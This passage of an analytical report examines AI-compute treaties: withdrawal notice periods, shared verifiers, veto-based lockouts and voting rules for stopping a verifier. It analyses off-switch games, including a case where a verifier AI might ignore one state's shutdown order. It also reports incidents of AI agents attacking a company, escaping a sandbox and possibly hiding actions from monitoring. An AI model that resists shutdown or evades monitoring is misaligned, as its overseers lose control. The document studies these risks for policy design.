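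Catastrophe may also be worth much less than 0. If it is worth −1 and defeat is still worth 0.5, the threshold returns to 11%. If defeat is worth 0 instead, the threshold falls to about 6%. Nobody knows which values a government would use, so the 11% figure is best read as an illustration.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing to build superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and assign no value to losing, their formulas imply that each will keep pausing alongside its rival if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If the rival is racing, catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad for a state to prefer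 pausing. Between these two figures, each state wants to pause only if the other does, so a trusted verifier would help most in this range.

Racing is more tempting in their model than in Aarne and Petrie's, partly because a pause doesn't preserve the balance of power. One side still wins eventually, so two equal states that both pause each have an even chance of winning. A verifier would be more useful if the states also agreed on what happens after the pause.

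*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that even the prospect of a very damaging disaster would not deter a state from racing. In its model, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the danger, because its rival will go ahead anyway. That follows if neither state can see or influence what the other is doing. An agreement with reliable checks is meant to change this by making one state's restraint depend on the other's.

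### Which agreement is more stable?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, whether defection is worthwhile depends mainly on how large a lead the first defector can build. Under a verification-only agreement, state A can break the limits at once, but so can state B. If B detects the breach quickly and responds, A's chance of winning stays near 50%, and if winning is worth 1.5, defection isn't worthwhile at any level of risk.

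Under enforced rules, A would have to find a way around the locks. If it succeeded in secret, B's chips would still be locked after B discovered the breach, and A might have a 90% chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe would then have to be at least 26% to deter A. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable, as long as its checks were fast and its norms reduced the danger.

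That conclusion depends on B responding immediately, which NATO members did not do when Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. A delay of even 100 days could make an AI cap fail. A fast response is also dangerous, because both sides would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. Enforced rules would be safer if a few hours of rule-breaking could do irreversible harm, though Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025.

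The model also allows only two choices, to cooperate or to defect, and any detected breach ends the agreement. Real states can refuse one inspection, delay an update, or admit a small violation and offer extra access to make up for it. In the model, A would never defect at high levels of risk, however certain it was of winning. In reality, a state with an overwhelming lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety.

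More importantly for a shared verifier, the model leaves out the possibility that a state will withhold its signature to extract concessions. When A refuses to sign version 2, it breaks no rule and starts no race, so it would count as cooperating in the model even after every chip has locked. Whether A gains by refusing depends on how long each state can manage without its chips and how much the other will concede to get them back. An agreement could pass Aarne and Petrie's test easily and still give A a reason to threaten a shutdown every three months.

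## How much notice draft AI agreements require

Two research proposals for limiting AI by treaty include detailed exit terms. One requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and surrender its AI chips, while the other requires only four months' notice. The difference mostly reflects two worries: that a member will leave to race ahead, and that an outsider will overtake the members while they are still bound by the treaty.

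### Twelve months, and no chips afterwards

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many. A technical body would monitor AI chips, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

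The exit article copies the ABM Treaty's supreme-interests clause but doubles the notice period from six months to twelve. It also omits the treaty's requirement that the departing state give its reasons.

In those twelve months, the state must help the technical body and the council members certify that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems" once it has left. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

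A state that withdraws is still subject to what the draft calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any member may sabotage that state's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The same rule applies to current members and states that never joined.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit measures go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties. Some treaties bind a state after it leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a member withdraws. But this demands much less of a state than requiring it to dismantle an industry before it withdraws.

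### Four months, or no exit clause

Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a different scenario. The NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computation used in AI training. An outsider that was well behind them obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free of the cap by the time the data centre opens, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

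This assumes that the members can't prevent or foresee the outsider's growth, and that data centres won't become quicker to build. If the members tracked chip sales well enough to notice the purchase a year earlier, they could accept a longer notice period.

Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Finke argues that states have used such clauses controversially, in the ABM Treaty and the NPT, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was relatively successful. But the naval treaty is better evidence for a fixed period without exits than for having no exit at all, because it let members leave on two years' notice without giving a reason, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to leave on the first possible date, and was building the largest battleships in history by the end of 1937.

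Finke's agreement would also have a fixed term. It would last five years, and the members could then extend it by two, so a member without an exit clause would not be bound indefinitely. It might also be able to leave early under the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could count as a fundamental change of circumstances. But members who dropped the exit clause because they judged outsiders too weak would struggle to claim that they had not foreseen the change. Even if the argument succeeded, the convention's usual three-month wait would make this route only slightly faster than the four-month exit clause.

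### The clause that governments have agreed

Governments have already negotiated one AI treaty with an exit clause. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, drew up a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Under Article 35, a party may leave at any time without giving a reason. Its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so notice received on 10 January takes effect on 1 May.

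| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months | Between 3 and 4 months |
| Grounds for leaving | Supreme interests | Extraordinary events | None needed |
| Extra duties before leaving | Give up large groups of AI chips and chip-making equipment | None proposed | None |
| After leaving | Members may still use force to stop superintelligence | No special terms | No special terms |

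The convention's notice period is close to Finke's, but this is weak support for four months. The convention doesn't cap training or cover national defence, so a state that left would gain no sudden advantage over the others, and they would not need much warning. The negotiators also seem to have used a standard formula, since the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has the same notice rule.

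### Notice periods in other treaties

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined 86 international agreements on many subjects. It found that agreements whose members have an incentive to defect tend to have longer notice periods, according to a summary in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). According to Finke, four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86, so most of the others require more.

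A cap on AI training has a severe enforcement problem, because one hidden run could be enough to win. Negotiators who followed the usual pattern would choose a notice period well above four months. But the pattern describes what negotiators chose and doesn't show that the longer periods worked.

Peacock and colleagues studied 619 environmental agreements, mainly using signatures from 2004 to 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. One explanation is that a long notice period also protects a state from the sudden departure of others, and a state that expects to stay gives up little to get that protection.

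They also found that states prefer exit clauses like those they have signed before. That would make states more likely to accept the supreme-interests clause, which most governments know from the NPT, and less likely to accept a demand that a departing state surrender its chips. But Peacock and colleagues expect familiarity to matter most when a clause imposes little burden, and governments would examine an AI treaty much more closely than a routine fisheries agreement.

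Leaving out the exit clause would not be very unusual. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70% of the agreements in a broader sample allow withdrawal, which leaves about 30% that do not. Only 13 agreements, around 6%, have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date. Finke's agreement would not be one of them, because it would end after five years.

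### How long is long enough?

Suppose State A gives notice and State B stays. B needs some time to protect itself, which could mean building a data centre and training a model of its own. Call this the response time and count it from the day of A's notice. If A keeps to the cap and leaves its meters on until the notice period ends, B is safe when:

notice period + breakout time ≥ response time

Suppose B needs 12 months to be ready, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre in the figures Finke uses. Suppose also that A's breakout time is four months, enough for the 100-day run from the earlier example and about three weeks of preparation. The notice period must then be at least eight months. A 12-month notice period would leave B four months to spare. Under Finke's four-month notice period, A could finish its forbidden model four months before B was ready.

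The breakout time will probably shrink while the treaty is in force, as algorithms improve and A buys more chips. If it fell from four months to two, B would need ten months' notice instead of eight. But B would never need more than 12 months, because by then it would be ready even if A could break out overnight. This is a good reason to make the notice period as long as the response time, which avoids having to estimate the breakout time.

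### When an outsider is catching up

If another state, D, hasn't signed and will be able to start a run at the cap in four months, A will want to be free to compete by then, so its notice period can be no longer than four months. B still needs at least eight months' notice from A, so no single notice period satisfies both.

How often this conflict arises depends on the figures. The table shows, in months, the shortest notice that protects B and the longest notice that lets A compete with D.

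| B's response time | A's breakout time | D's catch-up time | Shortest notice | Longest notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 (no solution) |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If B and D take equally long to build a data centre, and neither has to do anything else, some notice period always works. The conflict arises only if D builds faster than B or has a head start. A head start is quite plausible. D might keep a 12-month build secret for the first eight months, so that A learns of it with four months left.

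Scher and colleagues estimate that after a deal between the United States and China alone, the next-closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is compatible with Finke's estimate of four months, which begin only once the outsider has its chips and is building. If the members watched outsiders closely from the start, they could have most of that time as warning.

A and B could also agree to raise the cap together. If D threatens both of them, they could do this in a day, and neither would have to leave the treaty. The treaty could then keep a long notice period for a state that leaves alone. But B might refuse, perhaps because D is its ally, or might ask for something in return. A would then be bound for at least eight months, while D caught up in four.

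Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would refuse to sell D chips, impose sanctions on it and, if necessary, attack its data centres, so A would not need to race it. Whether twelve months' notice is too long therefore depends largely on whether a coalition could stop an outsider. Success seems likely if D is a small country that imports its chips, and much less likely if D has nuclear weapons.

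### If the meters go off on the first day

All of this assumes that A keeps sending data during the notice period. If A unplugs its meters on the day it gives notice, B has to assume that the forbidden run starts that day. The notice period then drops out of the sum, and B is safe only if:

breakout time ≥ response time

If A can break out in four months and B needs 12 to respond, cutting off monitoring at the start of the notice period leaves B eight months short, whether the treaty promised four months' notice or 12. If A cuts it off later, only the months of notice with data count. Three months of data plus four months of breakout time would give B seven of the 12 months it needs. North Korea likewise cut off monitoring before it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

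The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to switch off a site's chips if the technical body can't tell what they are doing, and to let inspectors or other approved checks confirm that they stay off. This fail-closed rule applies for as long as the state is a member, including during its notice period. B could also demand an explanation, and A would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. A state that has decided to race would ignore these rules, but B would know within a week instead of waiting out the notice period. For that early warning to help, the treaty should also release B from the cap as soon as A blocks verification.

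### Six and twelve months of AI progress

AI changes faster than the weapons that arms-control notice periods were designed for. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it grows almost threefold during the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required and eightfold during the twelve months that Scher and colleagues propose. Over those twelve months, a developer whose models could do 16-hour tasks at the start would have models that could do 128-hour tasks by the end, which is more than three weeks of full-time work for a person.

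The rate is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. The table shows how many times longer the tasks become at each rate.

| Doubling time | After 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.6 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
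| 7 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length the best model it tested had reached by spring 2026, so nobody can be confident that the four-month rate has continued since.

These figures describe companies with no cap and a growing supply of chips. A and B would both be under the cap during the notice period, so neither would gain this much on the other. The figures are more relevant to D, which has no cap. But D would probably have fewer chips than the companies that set the trend, and so would improve more slowly. The disadvantage of a long notice period for A is that D makes progress while A waits. If no outsider is close, a twelve-month notice period is only slightly worse for A than a six-month one.

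### Is there still a right to leave?

By the calculation above, twelve months' notice with the meters on would already give B enough time to respond. Scher and colleagues would also take A's chips because they don't think any response would help. In their view, superintelligence built anywhere with current methods could kill everyone, including people in countries that had a year to prepare. That makes the response time effectively infinite, so no notice period is long enough. The condition can then be met only by making the breakout time infinite too, which means ensuring that A can't build the dangerous system after it leaves.

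That logic is sound if they are right about the danger, but it leaves very little of the right to withdraw. As a member, A may run existing AI models on its chips under monitoring and buy more chips from other members. After leaving, it would have no large groups of chips, the members would not sell it new ones, and they could still bomb it for trying to build superintelligence. In return, it would be free of inspectors and the treaty's formal duties. A small country with few chips might find this worthwhile if it objected strongly to foreign inspectors. The United States or China would want to leave for the sake of its AI industry, which it would have to give up to leave lawfully.

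Losing its chips on withdrawal would be especially hard on a state with a good reason to leave. If a state found that the verifier was leaking its military secrets, it would have to either stay and let the leak continue or leave and lose its chips, even though it had broken no rule.

The article also requires A to "cooperate" with the effort to certify it, but doesn't state that the withdrawal fails without a certificate. If the year ends and the inspectors aren't satisfied, A could claim to have left anyway, as North Korea did without giving full notice. The treaty could prevent this by keeping A bound until it has its certificate. But B sits on the council whose members oversee the process, so B could then withhold approval until A made a concession. An independent technical panel with a deadline would reduce that risk.

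The certificate might not be worth much even if A cooperated, because the duty to hand over chips covers only groups larger than 16 H100s. By a rough calculation, one group of 16 running at half its peak 8-bit speed would need about two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. A hundred such groups working together could do it in about a week, or somewhat longer if their connections were slow. Inspectors would also have to find these small groups, which the treaty lets people keep outside monitored sites.

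A state that has decided to race would probably refuse to hand over any chips. Demanding them could still be useful, because B would learn from the refusal what kind of withdrawal it faced. B may not want to spend billions responding to a harmless one. If B needs 12 months to respond, and A must give 12 months' notice and then needs four more to break out, B can wait until the end of the fourth month before it starts. The draft sets no timetable for giving up chips, but it could require A to surrender a third of them by the end of the third month.

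Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that their draft doesn't use. Countries could keep their main data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the equipment if the owner left the treaty. The United States and China could also install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. A departing state then couldn't simply refuse to disarm. But either side could use its switch to hold the other's chips hostage while both were still members.

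## A verifier that nobody can stop

In most of the cases so far, a state could stop the checks too easily. A shared verifier could also keep running when it ought to stop. This could happen even if cutting the power would shut it down, because the people who want it off might have no lawful way to do it, might need a signature they can't get, or might face consequences they can't accept. The AI might also resist. The evidence for these risks comes from proposals, simple models and the conduct of AI companies.

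### No lawful exit

Suppose a treaty between State A and State B has no end date and forbids both withdrawal and suspension. In the treaty's third year, A installs a new cooling system that draws more power, and the AI model in State C misclassifies the extra power use as undeclared training. It reports A in breach every month, and each report obliges A to idle a tenth of its chips. A asks for a pause while engineers investigate. B, which is catching up with A in AI, refuses.

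A can still unplug its meters, and after enough false reports it probably will. Russia suspended New START although the treaty had no suspension clause. A ban on leaving therefore mostly restrains a state that wants to obey the law, which is also the state most likely to have an honest complaint. (A treaty that was merely silent on exit would be a little easier to leave, because the Vienna Convention sometimes implies a right to do so.)

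### A repair that one state can block

A missing signature is harder to get round when the rules are built into the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe what they call a one-sided failure, in which one state escapes the rules and then uses its veto to keep its rivals under them. In the example, it could happen like this:

1. A's engineers find a flaw in the software of the guarantee processor, the sealed device that enforces the rules on each chip. They can now lift the restrictions on thousands of chips without opening a single enclosure.
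2. A tells nobody, and on 1 March it starts a 100-day training run above the cap.
3. B finds out on 1 May. It asks the other approvers to sign a new version of the rules that would free its own chips too.
4. A refuses to sign, so the cap still binds B's chips but no longer binds A's.

A finishes its model on 9 June. If the devices had only verified the cap, B could have started its own run on 1 May and finished on 9 August, two months behind. With enforced rules, B can't start until it breaks its own locks or makes new chips without them.

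A could increase its lead by also refusing to renew the old rules, which would lock B's chips completely. B and C could prevent the lockout if two signatures were enough for an extension, but B would still be under the cap. A software repair wouldn't help B, because A would not install it, and on B's chips it would fix the only flaw that might have let B escape the cap too.

Aarne and Petrie think that the mere possibility of such a disadvantage could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They suggest, among other things, giving each chip two guarantee processors, made by rival blocs, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. A flaw in one processor would then not be enough. But both would follow the same specification, so a mistake in it could affect both.

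They also suggest that inspectors test one in every thousand finished devices at random. If A had tampered with 1,000 devices in the factory, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. This is a reasonable defence against altered hardware, but a much weaker one against a flaw in the standard software, because every device has that flaw and the testers may not recognise it.

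The states could instead replace the veto with a vote. If four votes out of five were enough to change the rules, the other four could free their chips without A's vote. But four states could also vote to harm the fifth, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only it uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

All the approvers could also sign an emergency release in advance. C would hold the file and hand it over only after confirming that someone had escaped the cap. B would then depend on C's judgement instead of A's signature, but anyone who stole the file could end the agreement.

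### Too dependent to switch it off

A and B may also agree that the verifier is faulty and still be afraid to stop it. Suppose that in the fourth year engineers find a weakness that would let an outsider forge the monthly findings. Fixing it would take the verifier offline for a month. Each state has a large stock of chips that it could use for forbidden training the day the verifier goes offline, and each suspects that the other would. So they leave the verifier running and hope that nobody else finds the weakness.

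Aarne and Petrie call such a stock a "compute overhang" and fear a sudden race if a verification-only agreement collapses. A long repair could have a similar effect.

The problem gets worse as the agreement succeeds. If each state's computing power doubled every year, a training run that took 100 days at the start would take less than two weeks after three years, provided the run could use all the extra chips. A state could then complete two whole runs unseen if the verifier were offline for a month. By then, the states might also have dismissed the inspectors and analysts who could have covered the gap.

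A fail-closed rule would remove the fear of a race, but the states might then keep a faulty verifier running to protect their hospitals and banks. A limit on the total number of chips in data centres seems a better remedy. Aarne and Petrie point out that states could check such a limit by tracking chip sales, without any special hardware. A and B could also stop the verifier for a day or two every few months and rely on human inspectors, to find out how well this backup works before they need it.

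### Why an AI might accept a stop order

Even if both states order the AI model to shut down, it might not comply. In tests, current models mostly comply with such orders, but researchers have reported exceptions.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the AI is a robot that can disable the switch before a human presses it. If the robot is certain of its goal, it has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational, because a mistaken human might stop it from doing something useful. If it is unsure what the human wants, it has a reason to wait, because whether the human presses the switch gives it information about that.

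Suppose a company uses an AI model to check its own data centre, and the model is about to report a breach. A correct report is worth 10 to the company, a false one is worth −10, and no report is worth 0. The model estimates a 60% chance that the report is correct.

- If it disables the switch and reports at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
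- If it waits for a manager who knows the truth and blocks only false reports, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the manager prevents the harmful mistakes. If she is wrong a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is still more than 2 as long as e is below 40%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

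### When the order comes from a rival

*The Off-Switch Game* models a single human, whose interests the robot is trying to serve. Extending the argument to A and B gives a less reassuring result.

Suppose the model is about to report that A is in breach, with the same numbers as before, except that the values are now for A and B jointly. A wants to block the report whether it is guilty or innocent, so its order to stop is no evidence of whether the report is true. B has the opposite bias, and in the worst case would let any report against A go ahead.

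| Who can block the report | What they do | Expected value to A and B jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The report goes out | 2 |
| A alone | Blocks it whether true or false | 0 |
| B alone | Never blocks it | 2 |
| A and B together | B refuses, so the report goes out | 2 |
| Independent experts who are wrong 10% of the time | Block most false reports and few true ones | 5 |

An AI that cared only about the joint interest would have a reason to wait for the experts, but it would do better to ignore A. Being unsure of its goals would not make it obey a stop order that it expected A to give anyway. Engineers could train it to obey every authorised order, but A could then silence the AI at will.

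*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the model because the robot doesn't learn the human's preferences. It recasts the problem as a signalling game, a standard model in which one player has private information and another tries to infer it from the first player's actions. A signal in such a game can become informative if the sender loses more by sending it when it is false. For example, A could agree to stop all its large training jobs while the verifier is off. A would lose some lawful work even if it were innocent, but if it were guilty it would also have to interrupt its forbidden run. The AI and B would then have more reason to take the order seriously.

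The joint interest is also hard to define. The same 2025 work starts from the principle that the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. When A and B want opposite things, someone has to decide how much weight to give each state's preferences, and neither state is likely to leave that decision to the other's engineers.

In the example, a disobedient AI would be the easiest of these problems to handle. The model runs in one building, issues one line a month and has no control over the power supply, so a guard could switch it off regardless of what it calculated. The danger would be greater if it also issued the licences for A's and B's chips, or ran on computers in several countries.

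### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped some of its own systems twice in 2026. After its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company also paused one type of training on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It acknowledged "great cost and delays".

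It also set a rule for future alarms. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The shutdown system was at fault; the model had not refused an order. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. According to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards"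 and that it expected to pause again.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws the agents found.

OpenAI could decide by itself when to stop, what to repair and when to restart, but A and B would have to agree on all three. Even the 30-minute rule would be difficult for them, because they would first need to settle whose staff could dismiss an alarm. If they agreed to stop the verifier when in doubt, A could raise an alarm whenever it wanted the verifier off, but if they agreed to leave it on, a faulty verifier would keep running while they argued. Restarting could be hardest, since a state that was glad to be free of the checks might never say it was confident in the repair.

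Two owners can also disagree in good faith. While OpenAI was pausing in August, Anthropic said its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies could have been right, because they were judging different models. A and B would be judging the same machine, with opposite interests in the answer.

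A single owner can act quickly, but the same company that stops the system also decides when it is safe. In October two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg notes that the groups had not verified this. A restart that needed B's approval would be slower, but if B gave it, outsiders would have more reason to believe that the repair had worked.

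### Institutions that don't wear out

Stopping a faulty verifier late would be bad, but some researchers worry about a worse case, in which nobody could ever change an institution. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do all the mental work people can do could allow an institution to pursue the same aims for millions of years or longer.

They argue that an institution could preserve its founders' instructions as digital data, with many copies and regular checks for errors. AI systems could then apply those instructions to situations the founders never imagined. If the institution was more powerful than anyone who opposed it, it could also prevent the kinds of disruption that brought down earlier ones. Past institutions changed because foreigners intervened, leaders grew old and died, subjects rebelled, or new technology and social change favoured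 different values. AI officials would not age, and the institution could replace any that failed with an exact copy.

One difficulty is that an AI's aims might shift as it learns. People's values seem to be a mix of habits and intuitions, and if the same is true of AI systems, new experiences could change their values. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the institution could keep copies of the original systems and consult them when a newer one's aims might have changed. This seems plausible, but only if the original systems had the intended aims, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

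Their main claim is that such an institution is possible. They discuss separately whether anyone will build one and whether it would be a good thing.

The verifier in State C is far from this because it can't defend itself, but several measures against hostage-taking would bring it closer. A and B might store copies of the machine in several countries so that no single host state can switch it off, let it license chips automatically so that no approver can withhold a signature, and add guards to keep intruders out. Each measure would make sense by itself, but together they would give the verifier copies, control over computing and protection from interference, which are roughly what a lasting institution needs.

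New inventions would probably undermine a fixed verifier long before a million years had passed. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that this source of disruption would disappear only once people had invented every major technology. An agreement made in the 2020s would come long before that point. If better algorithms made dangerous training possible with a tenth of the computing power, a verifier that nobody could update would keep certifying that both states were under the old cap, even though that cap no longer prevented dangerous training.

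### A lasting promise or a lasting mistake

There is still a good case for making some commitments hard to undo. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with a strong military that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its forces while they still give it an advantage. Suppose B is in this position. A promise that A can drop in four months gives B little reason to wait, because B may be much weaker by the time A drops it. Rules that A can't change alone would give B a lasting say over AI, and so a reason not to attack.

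But the longer the rules last, the more likely someone is to discover a serious error in them. If there is a 5% chance each year of discovering one, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten years and 92% over fifty. The 5% is only an illustration, and it may be too low for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. If neither state could change the rules, B would be protected if A changed its mind, but the two states would also be unable to correct the error.

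A and B could reduce the conflict by committing to the cap for longer than to any particular verifier. For example, they might agree to a ten-year cap and let independent engineers repair or replace the verifier during that time without either state's approval. B would keep its assurance about A's training runs, and A would not have to live with a faulty cooling alarm for a decade.

Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a repair. If the engineers corrected the way the verifier counts computation, and the new method gave figures 10% higher, some runs that had been legal would now exceed the cap. A and B could reasonably disagree about whether the engineers had fixed a bug or changed the treaty.

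## Comparing the rules: who may stop, for how long and with what effect

The table compares the main cases from arms control and international inspections.

| Case | Who could stop the checks | Stated ground | Notice | What stopped | What continued | Did the checks resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Neither side; each used its own satellites | Weapons programmes in other countries | Six months | No checks, though the limits ended | Satellites and START inspections | They never stopped |
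| Open Skies, 2020 | Any member, by leaving | Russian limits on flights; the treaty required no reason | Six months | Flights between the United States and Russia | Other members' flights | No |
| North Korea, 2002–03 | The host state | American hostility and the end of oil deliveries | Nine days for the cameras; one day claimed for the treaty | All IAEA monitoring | Outside intelligence | In part, from 2007 to 2009 |
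| Iraq, December 1998 | Iraq, or a state able to bomb it | The inspectors' safety | About a day | Everything but a yearly nuclear check | The oil embargo | After almost four years |
| Russian test-monitoring stations, 2019 | The host state | Network faults | None | Four radiation stations | The rest of the network | Two stations, within about ten days |
| New START, 2022–23 | Each side, at its own bases | Travel rules, then American policy on Ukraine | None in 2022; a week in 2023 | Inspections, data and most notices | Launch warnings, satellites and a promise to keep the limits | No |
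| Iran's recordings, 2021–22 | The host state | Missing sanctions relief | About two months in 2021 | The view of centrifuge production | Uranium checks at the enrichment plants | No |
| Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025 | Iran, or a state able to bomb it | Attacks, and threats of more | None | Inspections at most sites | Visits to Bushehr and satellite pictures | In part in late 2025; only at Bushehr since February 2026 |
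| UN panels on Syria, North Korea and Iran, 2017–26 | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Disputed findings and disputed sanctions | The mandate's expiry date | UN reports on violations | The bans themselves | Not at the UN |

In six of the nine cases, the state with the inspectors or equipment on its territory could stop the checks whether or not the agreement allowed it. Only the two American withdrawals came with six months' notice, and in both, leaving gave the United States no quick military advantage. The UN panels are a different exception, because Russia could end them with a vote in New York, without access to any site.

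None of these arrangements set a date for stopped checks to restart automatically, so a stop lasted until somebody negotiated or forced its end, which can take a long time. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the dialogue on nuclear risks promised in Shenzhen has no time frame, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

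The case of the Russian monitoring stations had the best outcome, probably because the rest of the network had already detected the explosion and Russia had little to gain from a longer interruption in their data.

All nine cases involve an agreement that somebody left or obstructed, so the table can't show how often this happens or which rules prevent it. It omits the START inspections, for example, which ran for about 15 years.

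### Counting votes

A treaty could specify how many states must agree before anyone stops the verifier. Engineers face a similar choice when they design emergency shutdowns for industrial plants. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* distinguishes the error of a safety system that fails to act when it should from that of one that acts when it shouldn't. For a shared verifier, the equivalent errors are a blocked stop, where a needed halt doesn't happen, and an abusive stop, where a state halts a working verifier for its own advantage.

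Suppose that each state has a 5% chance each year of wanting an abusive stop and a 20% chance of refusing a stop that is needed, and that the states decide independently. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either chance.

In this example, either of two states can stop the verifier, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so abusively and a 20% chance of refusing a needed stop. An abusive stop happens unless both states refrain, so its chance is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A needed stop fails only if both refuse, and the chance of that is 0.2², or 4%.

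If both sides must agree to a stop, an abusive stop happens only if both want one, a chance of 0.05², or 0.25%. But either side can then block a needed stop by refusing, so the chance that a needed stop is blocked rises to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

Under a two-of-three rule, the chance of an abusive stop is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance of a blocked stop is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

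| Who must agree to a stop | Abusive stop in a given year | Needed stop blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One particular state | 5% | 20% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 4% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 36% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 5.8% |

Plant engineers find the same pattern. According to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, a shutdown that needs both of two devices reduces false alarms but doubles the chance of a failure to act, while a shutdown that either device can trigger does nothing to reduce false alarms. The refining trade magazine PTQ (2024) notes that a two-of-three system reduces both kinds of error but doesn't beat the best two-device system on either. The table shows the same result, with error rates of 0.7% and 10.4% for two-of-three, compared with 0.25% and 4% for the best two-device systems.

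The first column gives a yearly chance, while the second applies only when the verifier needs stopping. If it needs stopping about once in ten years, switching from the either-state rule to the both-states rule would prevent about 9.5 abusive stops per century and block about 3.2 more needed ones. The either-state rule is therefore better only if a blocked stop does at least three times as much harm as an abusive one. That could easily be true if an intruder has taken over the verifier, but probably not if its clock is slightly wrong.

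### Why rivals don't decide independently

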